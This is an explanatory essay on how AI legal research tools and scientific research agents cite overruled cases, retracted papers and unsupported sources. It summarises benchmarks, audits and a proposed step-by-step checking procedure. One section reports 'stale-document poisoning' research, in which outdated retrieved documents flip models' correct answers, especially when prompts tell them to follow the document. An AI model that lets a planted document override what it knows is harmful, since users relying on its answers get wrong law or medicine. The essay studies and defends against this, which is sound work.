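Legal publishers sell AI research tools that answer questions using the publisher's own database of cases and statutes. Such a tool should be less likely to invent a case than a chatbot that answers without searching a database, and some publishers advertised theirs as free of hallucinations. The first systematic test, in 2024, found that the tools still misdescribed real cases and sometimes stated overruled law as current.

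### How retrieval-augmented generation works and fails

A model working from memory can apply outdated law. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* describes how OpenAI's o3 model applied the *Chevron* doctrine on a law school exam. Under that doctrine, courts deferred to government agencies' reasonable readings of unclear statutes. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in June 2024, after the model's knowledge cutoff in May.

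Retrieval-augmented generation gives the model newer text to work from. Software typically converts the user's question and the documents in a database into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then picks the documents whose numbers are closest to the question's. It adds text from those documents to the question, and the model writes an answer from both. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) compares this to an open-book exam.

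Each step can fail. Suppose a lawyer asks whether a jury may hear about a murder victim's character. *Booth v. Maryland* and *Payne v. Tennessee* discuss that question in much the same words, so a search for similar text could fetch *Booth* and miss *Payne*. The model would then accurately report a rule that the Court has overruled. If the search does fetch *Payne*, the model might present *Payne*'s summary of *Booth* as the Court's own view. Or it might write a correct sentence from memory and cite a retrieved case that doesn't support it.

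A publisher could use its citator to exclude every case with a red signal from the search, but this would also remove the parts of those cases that are still good law, such as *Booth*'s ban on relatives' opinions about the sentence.

### The 2024 test of Lexis and Westlaw

Magesh and colleagues assembled 202 legal questions and registered them publicly in March 2024, before testing the tools on them, so that they could not later pick the ones the tools got wrong. Eighty were general research questions, some from bar exam courses. Another 70 concerned differences between jurisdictions or changes in the law, including overturned cases. Twenty-two were based on a user's misunderstanding of the law, and 30 were about simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion.

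The researchers put the questions to Lexis+ AI and to two tools from Thomson Reuters, Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. Ask Practical Law AI searches only practice guides written by the company's lawyers. For comparison, they tested GPT-4 without a database.

They graded the answers by hand. An answer counted as hallucinated if it contained any false statement or cited a source, even a real one, for something the source does not support. It was incomplete if the tool declined to answer, did not address the question or cited nothing, and accurate if it was correct and properly supported. A fourth person, who had not seen the first three graders' marks, re-graded 48 answers and agreed with the original grades on 85.4% of them.

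| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 19% | 62% | About 1 in 6 |

Ask Practical Law AI seems to match Lexis+ AI in the last column only because it so often gave no usable answer. Excluding incomplete answers, the hallucination rate is about 21% for Lexis+ AI, 44% for Westlaw's tool and nearly 50% for Ask Practical Law AI.

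GPT-4 hallucinated on 43% of the questions, but the comparison with the legal tools isn't quite fair because the researchers had told GPT-4 to cite case law and not to hedge unless absolutely necessary. Those instructions may have led it to guess where it would otherwise have declined to answer.

Westlaw's answers were also longer than Lexis's, averaging 350 words against 219, and one false statement was enough to fail an answer. If Lexis+ AI had written 350 words at the same error rate per word, it would have hallucinated on about 26% of questions (1 − 0.83^(350/219)). Length might therefore explain roughly half of the gap between the two, though a lawyer still has to check the whole of a longer answer.

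The tools also tended to fail at different steps. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations but only 20% of Westlaw's, while reasoning errors contributed to 28% of Lexis+ AI's and 61% of Westlaw's. One of Westlaw's reasoning errors was the claim that a court had recognised users' intellectual property in the online game *Second Life*. The cited passage only described an announcement by the game's owner, the defendant.

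Magesh and colleagues labelled an error "inapplicable authority" when a tool relied on an overruled case or one from the wrong court or jurisdiction. Such errors contributed to 38% of Lexis's hallucinations and 23% of Westlaw's. Because Westlaw's tool hallucinated more often, these shares work out to similar fractions of all questions, about 6% for Lexis and 8% for Westlaw. They do not report a separate figure for overruled cases.

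Secondhand accounts of the study also need checking. The study found that the tools were most accurate on questions with a false premise, and that agreeing with a mistaken user contributed to at most 6% of any legal tool's hallucinations. LLRX cites it for nearly the opposite claim, that AI often makes up support for a user's mistaken premise instead of correcting it.

### Overruled law behind a valid citation

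When asked about abortion law, Lexis+ AI applied the "undue burden" test from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022). The answer cited *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, a real case that described *Casey*'s rule and that no court had overturned, instead of *Casey* itself. A lawyer who ran only the cited case through a citator might have found nothing wrong.

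Ask Practical Law AI made the same mistake. It gave the old rule even though it had found and cited three up-to-date articles that all discussed the reversal of *Roe v. Wade* and *Casey*. One had "Overturning of Roe v. Wade" in its title.

Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing any case. In one answer, it gave an exception to a doctrine about when courts of equity may also decide legal questions. The wording came from a Missouri decision that the state's supreme court had overruled on that issue, and the decision appeared only in the search results below the answer. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software wrote the sentence first and then removed any citation with a red flag in KeyCite, Westlaw's citator. If so, KeyCite had identified the bad case, and the software removed the warning along with the citation. They call this dangerous because it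 makes the statements most likely to be false harder to check.

### The vendors' objections

Both publishers disputed the findings. According to LLRX's post on the study, Thomson Reuters said that its internal tests had shown a lower hallucination rate, and it offered to work with Stanford on benchmarks. The post also quotes a blog's response that the companies had cited internal data without publishing it.

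The dispute was partly about what "hallucination" means. LexisNexis had promised "hallucination-free" linked citations, and its links did lead to real documents. This was a promise that its citations would pass the existence check used on briefs. Magesh and colleagues answered that a tool could keep this promise by linking to *Brown v. Board of Education* in reply to every question.

A more serious objection is that the questions were harder than a lawyer's usual ones. The researchers accepted that their rates did not estimate how often the tools fail in ordinary use. They chose difficult questions to test the claim that retrieval had solved the problem of hallucination, and because lawyers need research most when the law is unsettled or changing. A hallucination rate of one in six refutes that claim, even if the rate in daily work is much lower.

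LexisNexis released a second version of its tool after the researchers finished testing the first, and both publishers have since launched newer assistants. But in August 2026, *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* still cited the one-in-six rate as the finding of "a recent study".

Some evidence suggests current tools make similar errors. CoCounsel, Westlaw's newer assistant, produced the draft with false quotations in *United States v. Farris*. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports that in October 2026 a federal court reviewed filings whose author admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. Neither incident shows how often current tools make errors.

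### Newer tests of research tools

*From Process to Evidence* (2026) criticizes evaluations of legal AI for appearing slowly while the products change fast, and for each measuring a different task. The main independent comparison of products since Magesh and colleagues' is *VLAIR*, which the evaluation company Vals AI published in October 2025. It tested the legal tools Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, along with ChatGPT. Large law firms supplied 200 research questions with reference answers. Lawyers at another firm answered the same questions with any resource they liked except generative AI. Other lawyers and law librarians then scored the answers without knowing who or what had written them.

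The AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. On accuracy alone, ChatGPT scored 80%, the same as the average for the legal tools. On sources, the legal tools scored an average of six points higher than ChatGPT. ChatGPT beat the legal tools on sources only for questions that needed the latest information, probably because it could search the open web.

The evaluators gave partial credit, so an accuracy score of 80% does not mean that one answer in five was wrong. The lawyers may have lost points because they tended to write short answers that left out parts of the model answer. The score for sources combined their relevance with their validity, so it doesn't show how often a product cited overruled law.

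Neither LexisNexis nor Thomson Reuters appears in the published results. Vals AI let vendors withdraw before publication, and Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part and then kept its results private. Vendors with poor scores have the most reason to withdraw, so the published scores may be better than those of the market as a whole.

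Vals AI has since begun testing agents with Legal Research Bench, where an answer passes only if it meets every criterion. On Drozdov and colleagues' leaderboard for 5 November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first with 55.8% (116 of 208 questions), and the next four models were within two questions of it. Claude Opus 4.8, the best model in the original paper, scored 43.8%. Newer models did not always score higher. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 48.1% of the questions, but the later GPT-6 Sol passed only about 29%.

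Models with similar overall scores can also differ in how well they handle outdated law. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 41.8% overall and GPT-5.5 scored 40.4%, but on questions about whether a rule was still good law or how it had changed, Claude Sonnet 5 passed 55% and GPT-5.5 passed 31%. Those percentages would fit 16 and 9 correct answers out of 29, so the gap may be partly luck.

Passing every criterion is a demanding standard. In the original paper, Drozdov and colleagues found that no agent passed half of the questions, though the agents earned between 68% and 86% of the available points. In 4.3% of runs, the agent met every criterion but failed because a link was invalid or did not lead to the cited authority. The legal AI company Harvey uses a looser standard. According to Snorkel AI's *BigLaw Bench* page, which describes a research benchmark Snorkel built with Harvey, answers generally become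 unhelpful when they meet less than 60% of the criteria. A partly correct answer with good citations can still give a lawyer a head start, so the looser standard is reasonable if she then does the rest of the research, but not if she files the answer.

### Looking up citations in CourtListener

The nonprofit Free Law Project runs CourtListener, the free database that agents search in Legal Research Bench. Software can send it a volume and page number and get back the case found there. If the name matches the one in the brief, the citation passes the existence check. If a different name comes back, something is wrong. For example, Liu and colleagues discuss the citation "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348". The case at that page is *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.*

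A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret. The case might be invented, or it might be real but missing from CourtListener, whose collection is incomplete, especially for cases that have only a Westlaw number. Canadian courts can check citations more easily because CanLII, a free public database, has nearly all judgments since 2001. One Canadian tribunal said that checking whether a case exists takes only "a simple search on CanLII".

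Liu and colleagues measured how much search tools help language models find citation errors. They took excerpts from appeal briefs filed before 2022, planted errors in half of them, and added a set of case descriptions written by language models. The errors included invented cases, mismatched names, wrong page numbers, altered quotations and false holdings. They then asked models to find the errors, with and without tools for searching CourtListener and the web.

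| Checker | Share of errors found | Share of flags that were right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 without lookup | 58.2% | 36.9% |
| GPT-5 with lookup | 84.4% | 40.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash without lookup | 43.5% | 25.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with lookup | 66.9% | 16.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, with lookup | 62.8% | 76.1% |

GPT-5 missed 16% of the errors with lookup and 42% without it. Lookup also helped Gemini 2.5 Flash find more errors, but a smaller share of its flags were correct. The test included 132 correct citations for which CourtListener returned nothing. Gemini flagged 66% of them as hallucinated, apparently treating a gap in the database as proof that the case was invented. GPT-5 flagged 25% and often looked for the case elsewhere first.

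With lookup, GPT-5 found 95% of the altered quotations and 83% of the false holdings, but only 53% of the wrong page numbers. About a fifth of the opinions the agents retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers, which limits what any model can do. GPT-5 also ran out of its 30 steps on 29.5% of the excerpts, which typically contained just two citations, while whole briefs can contain hundreds.

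False alarms matter as much as misses. For every 100 errors in the test, GPT-5 with lookup would find 84 and raise about 122 false flags. Claude Opus 4.8 would find 63 and raise about 20. Real briefs usually contain far fewer errors than these excerpts, so a larger share of the flags would be false. In a set of briefs of the same length with ten errors, GPT-5 might find eight and raise around 120 false flags.

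### Filevine's test on sanctioned briefs

Filevine, whose criticism of Shepard's and KeyCite drew on Hellyer's audit, launched two checking tools in 2026. According to LegalTech Monitor, one is a citator that starts from a passage instead of a whole case. The lawyer highlights the sentence she wants to rely on, and the software looks for later opinions that cite the case and for opinions with similar reasoning, whether or not they cite it. Language models then write a report on the conflicts and rate how severe each is.

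The search for similar reasoning might find conflicting decisions that never cite each other, which ordinary citators miss. But a lawyer who checks only one passage may not learn that a higher court reversed the case on another issue. Filevine suggested highlighting the whole opinion but had not tested whether that works. Its CourtListener-based collection also lacks statutes and regulations, so the search may miss a legislature's change to a rule.

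The other tool checks briefs for invented cases, altered quotations and authorities that don't support the point they are cited for. Filevine tested it in an unpublished study. The company started with 1,314 matters in which judges had identified possible AI hallucinations and kept the 103 federal ones involving lawyers. Records were available for 68 of those. Filevine ran each brief through the tool and compared the results with the judge's order. It blocked web search so that the tool could not find news reports about the case.

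The tool verified 61.8% of the 2,073 citations and flagged the other 38.2% for a lawyer to review. It marked 8.4% as severe, meaning that they misdescribed a holding or cited a wrong or nonexistent case. It also caught some subtle misquotations, such as a brief that quoted a court as requiring fault "of the sanctioned party" where the opinion has "of the deponent". According to the study, the tool found the defects that judges had already identified.

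The percentages translate into a lot of reading:

| | Citations | Per brief | Time per brief at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| All flags | About 792 | 11.6 | 58 minutes |
| Severe flags only | About 174 | 2.6 | 13 minutes |

An hour per brief is a small amount of time to spend avoiding sanctions, and checking all 30 or so citations at the same pace would take two and a half hours. But a lawyer who read only the severe flags to save time would skip 618 others.

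The study doesn't show how many of the 792 flags were correct. Filevine counted citations that the tool could not access as problems, and some of those may be valid. Every brief produced at least one flag, which is unsurprising because each had already got a lawyer into trouble. Without a set of clean briefs, we can't tell whether the tool would also flag a third of the citations in a careful lawyer's work. Filevine could find out by running it on briefs from before 2022, as Liu and colleagues did, and having lawyers check the flags. The lawyers would also need to check a sample of the citations the tool marked as verified to estimate how many errors it missed.

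The study also did not test the citator. The brief checker looked for three kinds of error, which did not include reliance on overruled cases.

### What people do with the tools

All of these tests measure software, but a tool's error reaches a judge only if the lawyer leaves it in. Schwarcz and colleagues ran a randomised trial, summarised by LLRX, in which 127 law students did legal tasks with one of two AI tools or with no AI. Vincent AI used retrieval from a legal database, while OpenAI's o1-preview was a reasoning model without retrieval.

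Both o1-preview and Vincent AI made the students much more productive. Students using o1-preview produced better analysis but introduced hallucinations. Those using Vincent AI had about the same hallucination rate as students without AI.

That result is more encouraging than Magesh and colleagues' figures, but the two don't necessarily conflict. The trial assessed finished work, after the students had a chance to correct the tool's output. A low rate could mean that Vincent AI made few mistakes or that the students caught them. Hallucinations in finished work may also be too rare for a trial of 127 people to detect a moderate difference between the groups.

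To find out how carefully people check a tool's answers, researchers would have to plant known errors in them and record how many users open the source and notice. LLRX reports that Dahl and colleagues found no relationship between the confidence a model expressed and its accuracy, so users can't rely on how confident an answer sounds when deciding whether to check it.

Some users check the cases that these tools cite. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) said that the Westlaw and Lexis tools "often cite to cases that do not stand for the principles" claimed. The defender gave the example of an answer about temporary insanity in Missouri that sounded reasonable until one read the case. The sanctioned lawyers could also have checked but did not. These examples don't show what most lawyers do.

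### Why a separate record beats asking again

A check is more useful when its errors have different causes from those in the original answer. A model invents a case because the name and citation seem plausible, and it will probably confirm the case for the same reason. In *Mata*, ChatGPT confirmed a case it had invented, and in *Noland* the other AI platforms a lawyer used evidently missed the false quotations. Looking up a citation in a database shows whether the database has the case at the given page, however plausible the name is.

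Suppose a model produces 1,000 citations, of which 100 are invented. When asked to check them, it confirms 99% of the real ones and 80% of the invented ones. A database lookup matches 1% of the invented ones and only 90% of the real ones, because the database is incomplete. These rates are made up for illustration.

| Check | Citations that pass | Invented among them | Citations that fail | Invented among them |
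|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the model again | 971 | 80 (8.2%) | 29 | 20 (69%) |
| Look up the citation | 811 | 1 (0.1%) | 189 | 99 (52%) |

Before any check, 10% of the citations were invented. Asking again reduces that only to 8.2% among those that pass, while a citation that passes a lookup is almost certainly real. A failed lookup is much weaker evidence, since nearly half of the citations that fail are real. Someone has to search elsewhere for a citation that fails before calling it fake.

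Two checkers are not independent if they rely on the same database. Filevine's tools, Liu and colleagues' agents and Legal Research Bench all rely on CourtListener, so a case missing from it could cause errors in all three, though Filevine also uses some licensed material and the agents can search the web.

A separate record is also useful only for checking the information it contains. A lawyer can use CourtListener to confirm that *Reynolds* exists and what the opinion says, but not whether its rule is still good law. A citator shows how later courts have treated a case, but a lawyer who looks up only *Reynolds* is checking the wrong case. To catch Lexis's mistake, she would have to open *Reynolds*, see that the rule comes from *Casey*, and run the citator on *Casey*.

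## Research agents and withdrawn scientific papers

Scientists, like lawyers, cite sources to support their claims, but judges don't fine them for bad citations. Their closest equivalent to an overruled case is a retracted paper, which a journal has withdrawn because of problems discovered after publication. Copies usually remain available, so an AI research agent can find such a paper, quote it exactly and describe its findings correctly without noticing the retraction.

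### How retraction differs from overruling

*Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?* (Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a paper that named *Acinonyx kurteni* as the earliest known species of cheetah. The only fossil of the species turned out to be a forgery, and the paper was retracted in 2012. A report that now cites the paper for this claim passes the existence, quotation and support checks but fails the validity check, like a brief that cites the overruled part of *Booth v. Maryland*.

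Journals also have milder options. A correction fixes part of a paper without withdrawing the rest, while an expression of concern warns readers of unresolved doubts. Thelwall and colleagues collected 219 papers from lists of problematic research. Journals had retracted or withdrawn 153 of them, retracted and replaced 26, corrected or updated 12, and issued expressions of concern about 16. Another 11 had drawn criticism only elsewhere, and one had been retracted and then reinstated.

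A retraction normally withdraws a whole paper. *Payne v. Tennessee* overruled only part of *Booth*, which is closer to a correction. Retraction also doesn't settle whether a paper's claims are true, whereas a rule stops being law when a court overrules it. Journals also retract papers for plagiarism, duplicate publication and ethical violations, which may leave the findings intact. An author who learns that her source was retracted should look for another before dropping the claim.

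A finding can also lose its support without any retraction. Psychologists published many positive results on ego depletion, the idea that using self-control drains a limited supply of it. In 2016, a large study across several laboratories found little support for the effect. Chauhan (2026) warns in *Dead Science Walking* that an AI system that retrieved only the earlier papers could still propose ego depletion as a plausible research programme. A retraction check would not prevent this, since journals don't normally retract a study just because a later one contradicts it.

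### An index modelled on Shepard's

In *Citation Indexes for Science* (1955), Eugene Garfield proposed an index modelled on Shepard's, partly in the hope of eliminating "the uncritical citation of fraudulent, incomplete, or obsolete data". A scholar would look up a paper and find every later article that had cited or criticised it. Garfield thought that reducing uncritical citation would be enough to justify compiling the index.

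To test the idea, he searched more than 500 articles in one journal for references to Hans Selye's 1946 paper on the "general adaptation syndrome", and found 23 that cited it. His sample index entry marked each citing item as an original article, a review or an abstract, but not whether its author agreed with Selye. Shepard's first gummed columns had the same limitation. A reader looking for criticism had to open the citing articles one by one.

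Labelling every citation would have been a huge task. Garfield cited estimates of one to three million new scientific articles a year, compared with about 30,000 cases a year in Shepard's.

### What the retraction lists cover

Researchers can now look up retractions in a database built by the site Retraction Watch. Crossref, an organisation that registers identifiers for scholarly publications, acquired the database in 2023. Crossref reported at the time that its own records contained 14,000 retractions and the Retraction Watch database 43,000, or around 50,000 in total, excluding duplicates. Crossref's own records covered about 28% of that total, so software that relied on them alone would have missed most known retractions.

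The library of Hamburg University of Technology, TUHH (2026), reports that the database has since passed 63,000 retracted articles. Like citators, the database still has gaps and possible false alarms. On Crossref's forum in 2026, users reported that records had not been updated after some retractions by one publisher, and that 18 articles from another might be wrongly marked as retracted.

Retraction lists don't include flawed papers that publishers never retracted. Oppenlaender (2026), in *How Ten Publishers Retract Research*, analysed 46,087 retractions and found rates from 3.97 per 10,000 publications at Elsevier to 320.02 at Hindawi. Hindawi may have published more bad papers, or it may have looked harder for them. If publishers differ in how hard they look, the absence of a retraction is stronger evidence that a paper is sound at some publishers than at others.

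### Asking models about retracted papers

Thelwall and colleagues gave ChatGPT 4o-mini the titles and abstracts of 217 papers from their sample and asked it to assess each paper's quality 30 times. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction, a correction or an ethical problem. The model gave 73% of the papers average grades between "internationally excellent" and "world leading". The researchers also accidentally submitted two papers with a retraction notice in place of the abstract, and these averaged close to the bottom grade. So the model seems to have responded to a notice when it was in the text.

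They then took 61 claims from retracted papers and asked the model ten times whether each was true. Of the responses, 66% described the claim as true, partly true or consistent with research, and 1% described it as flatly false. The model endorsed the cheetah claim. Some of the other claims may be true, though, and the researchers did not test similar claims from sound papers for comparison.

Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, later asked three models directly about retraction. He gave them the titles and abstracts of 161 well-known papers, without web access. Journals had retracted the papers before October 2023, early enough for the retractions to have been in the models' training data. The best model recognised 29 of the retracted papers (18%), and the three together recognised only 36 (22%). The answers often cited the lack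 of any mention of a retraction in the text, so the models may have searched the abstract for a notice instead of recalling one. Only about 0.1% of the answers about sound papers wrongly called them retracted.

Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* describes a test in which Konradin Metze and colleagues gave 21 chatbots a list of 132 publications: 50 retracted papers by the notorious researcher Joachim Boldt, 50 of his valid papers, and 32 papers by other people named J. Boldt. On average, the chatbots found fewer than half of the retracted papers. They wrongly flagged almost 18% of Boldt's valid papers as retracted, but only about 4.5% of the other authors' papers, which suggests that they relied partly on his reputation.

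Deployed tools that search for literature are closer to research agents. *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues) tested nine free tools on 15 retracted papers between June and September 2025. The study asked each tool five questions about each paper, requesting an overview of its topic, relevant articles and a summary of the paper, then asking whether it was retracted and why. The table's middle column shows how many papers each tool handled correctly on all five questions, and the last column shows how many appeared without a warning in its answers to the first two.

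| Tool | All five answers correct | Retracted paper included without warning |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
| Claude | 7 | 6 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Gemini | 6 | 3 |
| Perplexity | 5 | 6 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 | 2 |
| Consensus | 0 | 6 |
| ScienceOS | 0 | 6 |
| SciSpace | 0 | 8 |

The last three are products for researchers. Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that some of them may rely on databases that don't add new retractions regularly. The last column is hard to interpret because a tool that failed to find a retracted paper got the same credit as one that deliberately left it out. With only 15 papers, small differences between tools could be due to chance, and paid versions may do better.

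### When an old document overrides a correct answer

Even a model that knows the current answer may abandon it after reading an outdated source. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 reversals in medicine, law, software and platform policy, including the overruling of *Chevron*. They measured how often an outdated document changed a correct answer into a wrong one:

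poisoning rate = (answers right without the document but wrong with it) ÷ (answers right without the document)

When the prompt presented the document neutrally, the rate was 30% for a Llama model and 37% for a Qwen model. When the prompt also told the models to follow the document, the rates rose to 66% and 75%. The higher rates partly measure obedience to the prompt, so the neutral rates are better evidence of how models treat old sources they happen to find. In a stress test of GPT-5.5, a newer model with more knowledge, one outdated document still overturned 74 of its 83 correct medical answers.

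The researchers also gave models the same old document and dated the question either before or after the guidance changed. Changing the date alone made little difference. When the prompt stated when the guidance had stopped applying, the larger Qwen model switched to the current answer in all 50 cases, and the larger Llama model did so in 47 or 50, depending on the format. This is encouraging for retraction checks, since a retraction notice also states that a source no longer holds. But an agent would have to find that information itself, because it wouldn't be supplied in the prompt as it was in this test.

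### Links that fail and references that never existed

Audits of research agents' reports have mostly examined other kinds of error, such as dead links. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested links from ten systems and found that between 5% and 18% did not work. It classed a dead link as stale if the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine had a copy of the page, and as hallucinated otherwise. Hallucinated links made up 3% to 13% of all links tested, though some of those pages may have existed without being archived.

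The two deep research agents together hallucinated 10.7% of their links, against 4.8% for models with ordinary search. The combined rate mostly reflects Google's agent, which supplied most of the links and hallucinated 13.3% of them. OpenAI's agent hallucinated 3.5% of its links.

This error is fairly easy to fix. Rao and colleagues gave three models a link-checking tool and let them revise their answers, which cut confirmed dead links to below 1%. A smaller model kept proposing links that the tool had already rejected. The tool couldn't classify 10–20% of links, often because of paywalls or sites that block software.

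Invented references have also reached scientific papers. Rao and colleagues mention a paper that its authors withdrew from ICLR, a machine learning conference, after reviewers identified AI-generated references. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found hallucinated citations at rates of 11% to 57% across commercial models. Those rates are for model output and don't measure how many invented references remain in published papers.

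### Real sources that don't support the claim

A working link can still lead to the wrong evidence. Onweller and colleagues had 14 models research 130 questions and write cited reports. Software extracted each citation with the sentences it covered, and another model judged whether the source supported them. Here are four of the models:

| Model | Links that worked | Claims the source supported |
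|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 38.9% |

The method probably exaggerates the problem. The software treated a citation at the end of a passage as covering every uncited sentence before it, and the judge counted uncertain cases as failures. More searching made the results worse. When the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150, GPT-5.4's share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17%, and Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 80% to 58%.

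In biomedicine, *OpenBioRQ* (2026) examined 4,649 citations with real identifiers from three models' answers. The cited source fully supported the claim in 37.4% of cases, partly supported it in 46.7%, and was the wrong paper in 15.9%. When a second model acted as judge, the last figure was 10.6%, so the exact rate depends on the judge.

Some errors are easy to spot once someone opens the source. In *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), a report stated that the UK competition authority closed an investigation into Amazon in February 2024, but the cited government page gave the date as 3 November.

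Checking is harder when the source is behind a paywall or repeats someone else's mistake. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) compared AI-written reviews with a collection of 102 articles on the Spanish plume, a weather pattern. Without university subscriptions, no tool found more than half of the articles. One tool's description of the plume matched several of the articles but contradicted the term's original definition. An auditor who checked the description only against those articles would have missed the mistake.

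### Measuring whether sources are still valid

*DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) objects that an audit that checks only whether the cited source supports a claim ignores cases where the source itself is outdated or disputed. A report that cited the cheetah paper accurately would get full marks. Checking claims against the wider literature is difficult even for specialists. In the study, PhD-level experts working without help correctly judged only 60.8% of hidden test claims in their own fields.

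Some evaluations consider whether a report is up to date. *DREAM* (2026) compared current reports with ones written from older knowledge, on questions such as TikTok's legal status in the United States. On an existing benchmark, the two sets had nearly the same score for comprehensiveness (50.02 for current reports, 50.04 for those with knowledge from January 2025). On DREAM's own measure, which checks for specific recent facts, current reports scored 79.35 and the older ones 44.80. But a report can include the latest facts and still cite a retracted paper.

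Newer information can also be wrong for the question. *LifeSearch* (2026) found that agents sometimes used current data when the user asked about an earlier period.

The test by Labenbacher and colleagues is the most direct evidence on whether deployed tools check validity, but it covers only 15 papers, and the tools date from mid-2025. None of the citation audits described above reports how often research agents cite retracted work without a warning. Chauhan argues that retraction status doesn't yet get enough attention in evaluations of AI scientist systems.

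An audit of ordinary reports would probably find few retracted papers. If agents picked papers at random from a publisher with Elsevier's retraction rate, a report with 100 citations would have about a 4% chance of including at least one retracted paper (1 − 0.999603¹⁰⁰). At Hindawi's rate, the chance would be 96%. Researchers could learn more by choosing topics with a prominent retracted paper, as Labenbacher and colleagues did. They could give current agents those topics, look up every cited paper in the Retraction Watch data, and check whether the report warns the reader about any retractions.

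Some developers have built validity checks into their agents. *Mind2Report* (2026) describes an agent instructed to judge whether each source is outdated, with shorter time limits for news than for regulations. Such limits can catch old prices, but the age of the cheetah paper would not have revealed the forgery.

*MagTrace* (2026) describes an agent that reads physics papers to work out the magnetic order of materials. Before the agent gives an answer, ordinary code checks the retraction status of every paper cited. If the answer cites a paper the rules exclude, the code sends the answer back to the model once for a replacement. The model can also mark a finding as contested when the current literature disputes it. The code can catch a recorded retraction even if the model has no information about it, but the agent still depends on the model's reading to catch a disputed finding in a paper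 that hasn't been retracted.

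## A checking duty for research agents

Settled law requires a lawyer who signs a brief to make a reasonable inquiry into its citations, whoever or whatever drafted it. None of the court rules and orders described so far puts a duty on an AI agent or requires a developer to build an agent that checks its sources. The procedure below is therefore an inference from what lawyers must do and how their checks have failed.

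### From citation to conclusion

An agent that relies on legal sources could check each one in this order:

1. Look up the citation in an authoritative record, such as a case database, and compare the name, court and date. If nothing is there, search elsewhere before calling the source invented.
2. Search the text for every quoted phrase, and note whether the words come from the ruling, a dissent or a summary of one side's argument.
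3. Compare the claim with the passage, reading far enough to learn what the court decided and who won.
4. Search for later treatment of the case, and of any older case that supplied its rule. Record the date of the search.
5. Read any negative treatment. Decide whether it affects the point at issue and whether the later court had the power to change the law there.
6. Keep the claim, qualify it or drop it.
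7. If a source fails, reopen every conclusion that rested on it.

Ordinary code can do most of the first two steps, and does them the same way every time. The next three require reading, where models and citators both make mistakes. An agent's judgment about later treatment therefore needs more human review than its report that a quotation matches.

How much of its work an agent should recheck depends on how the source failed. If a later court overruled a real case, the agent must revisit the conclusions that relied on it. If the source never existed, the process that produced it may have produced other fake sources, so the agent should recheck every citation from the same draft. The lawyers in *Lacey v. State Farm* did not do this after learning of two bad citations.

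### A memo with one partly overruled case

Suppose that a defence lawyer in Oklahoma is appealing a client's death sentence. At trial, the victim's daughter told the jury how kind her father had been and asked for a death sentence. The prosecutor dwelt on the father's kindness in his closing argument. The lawyer's research agent drafts a memo that relies on five U.S. Supreme Court decisions and reaches four conclusions:

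- The daughter's description of her father was inadmissible (*Booth v. Maryland*).
- Her request for a death sentence was inadmissible (*Booth* and *Bosse v. Oklahoma*).
- The closing argument violated due process because it dwelt on inadmissible evidence (*Booth* and *Darden v. Wainwright*).
- The state probably can't prove that these three errors were harmless (*Chapman v. California*). The client will therefore get a new sentencing hearing, where the jury must consider mitigating evidence (*Eddings v. Oklahoma*).

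All five decisions exist, and the quotations match. The agent then checks support and later treatment:

| Authority | Claim in the draft | Finding | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Booth* (1987) | Juries may not hear about the victim's character | *Payne v. Tennessee* overruled this part in 1991 | Drop |
| *Booth* (1987) | Juries may not hear relatives' opinions about the sentence | *Payne* left this part in place | Keep, and note the partial overruling |
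| *Bosse* (2016) | *Booth* is still good law | True only of the ban on relatives' opinions | Qualify |
| *Darden* (1986) | A prosecutor's argument violates due process if it makes the trial fundamentally unfair | No later decision found that changes this | Keep |
| *Chapman* (1967) | The state must prove a constitutional error harmless beyond a reasonable doubt | *Brecht v. Abrahamson* (1993) set a test easier for the state, but only for prisoners' later challenges in federal court | Keep for this appeal |
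| *Eddings* (1982) | The sentencer must consider relevant mitigating evidence | No later decision found that changes this | Keep |

Only one claim fails outright, but three of the four conclusions change. The first conclusion has lost its only authority. The third also fails because the prosecutor was talking about evidence the jury was allowed to hear, although *Darden* is still good law. The fourth depended on there being three errors, and the state will find it easier to argue that the one remaining error was harmless.

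The agent should not simply delete *Booth*, because the lawyer's best remaining argument depends on it. It should also look for other support for the first conclusion before deleting it. Under *Payne*, evidence about a victim can still be prejudicial enough to make a trial fundamentally unfair, though a daughter's description of a kind father is unlikely to be that prejudicial. *Payne* also allows but does not require states to admit such evidence, so the agent should check whether Oklahoma law sets its own limits.

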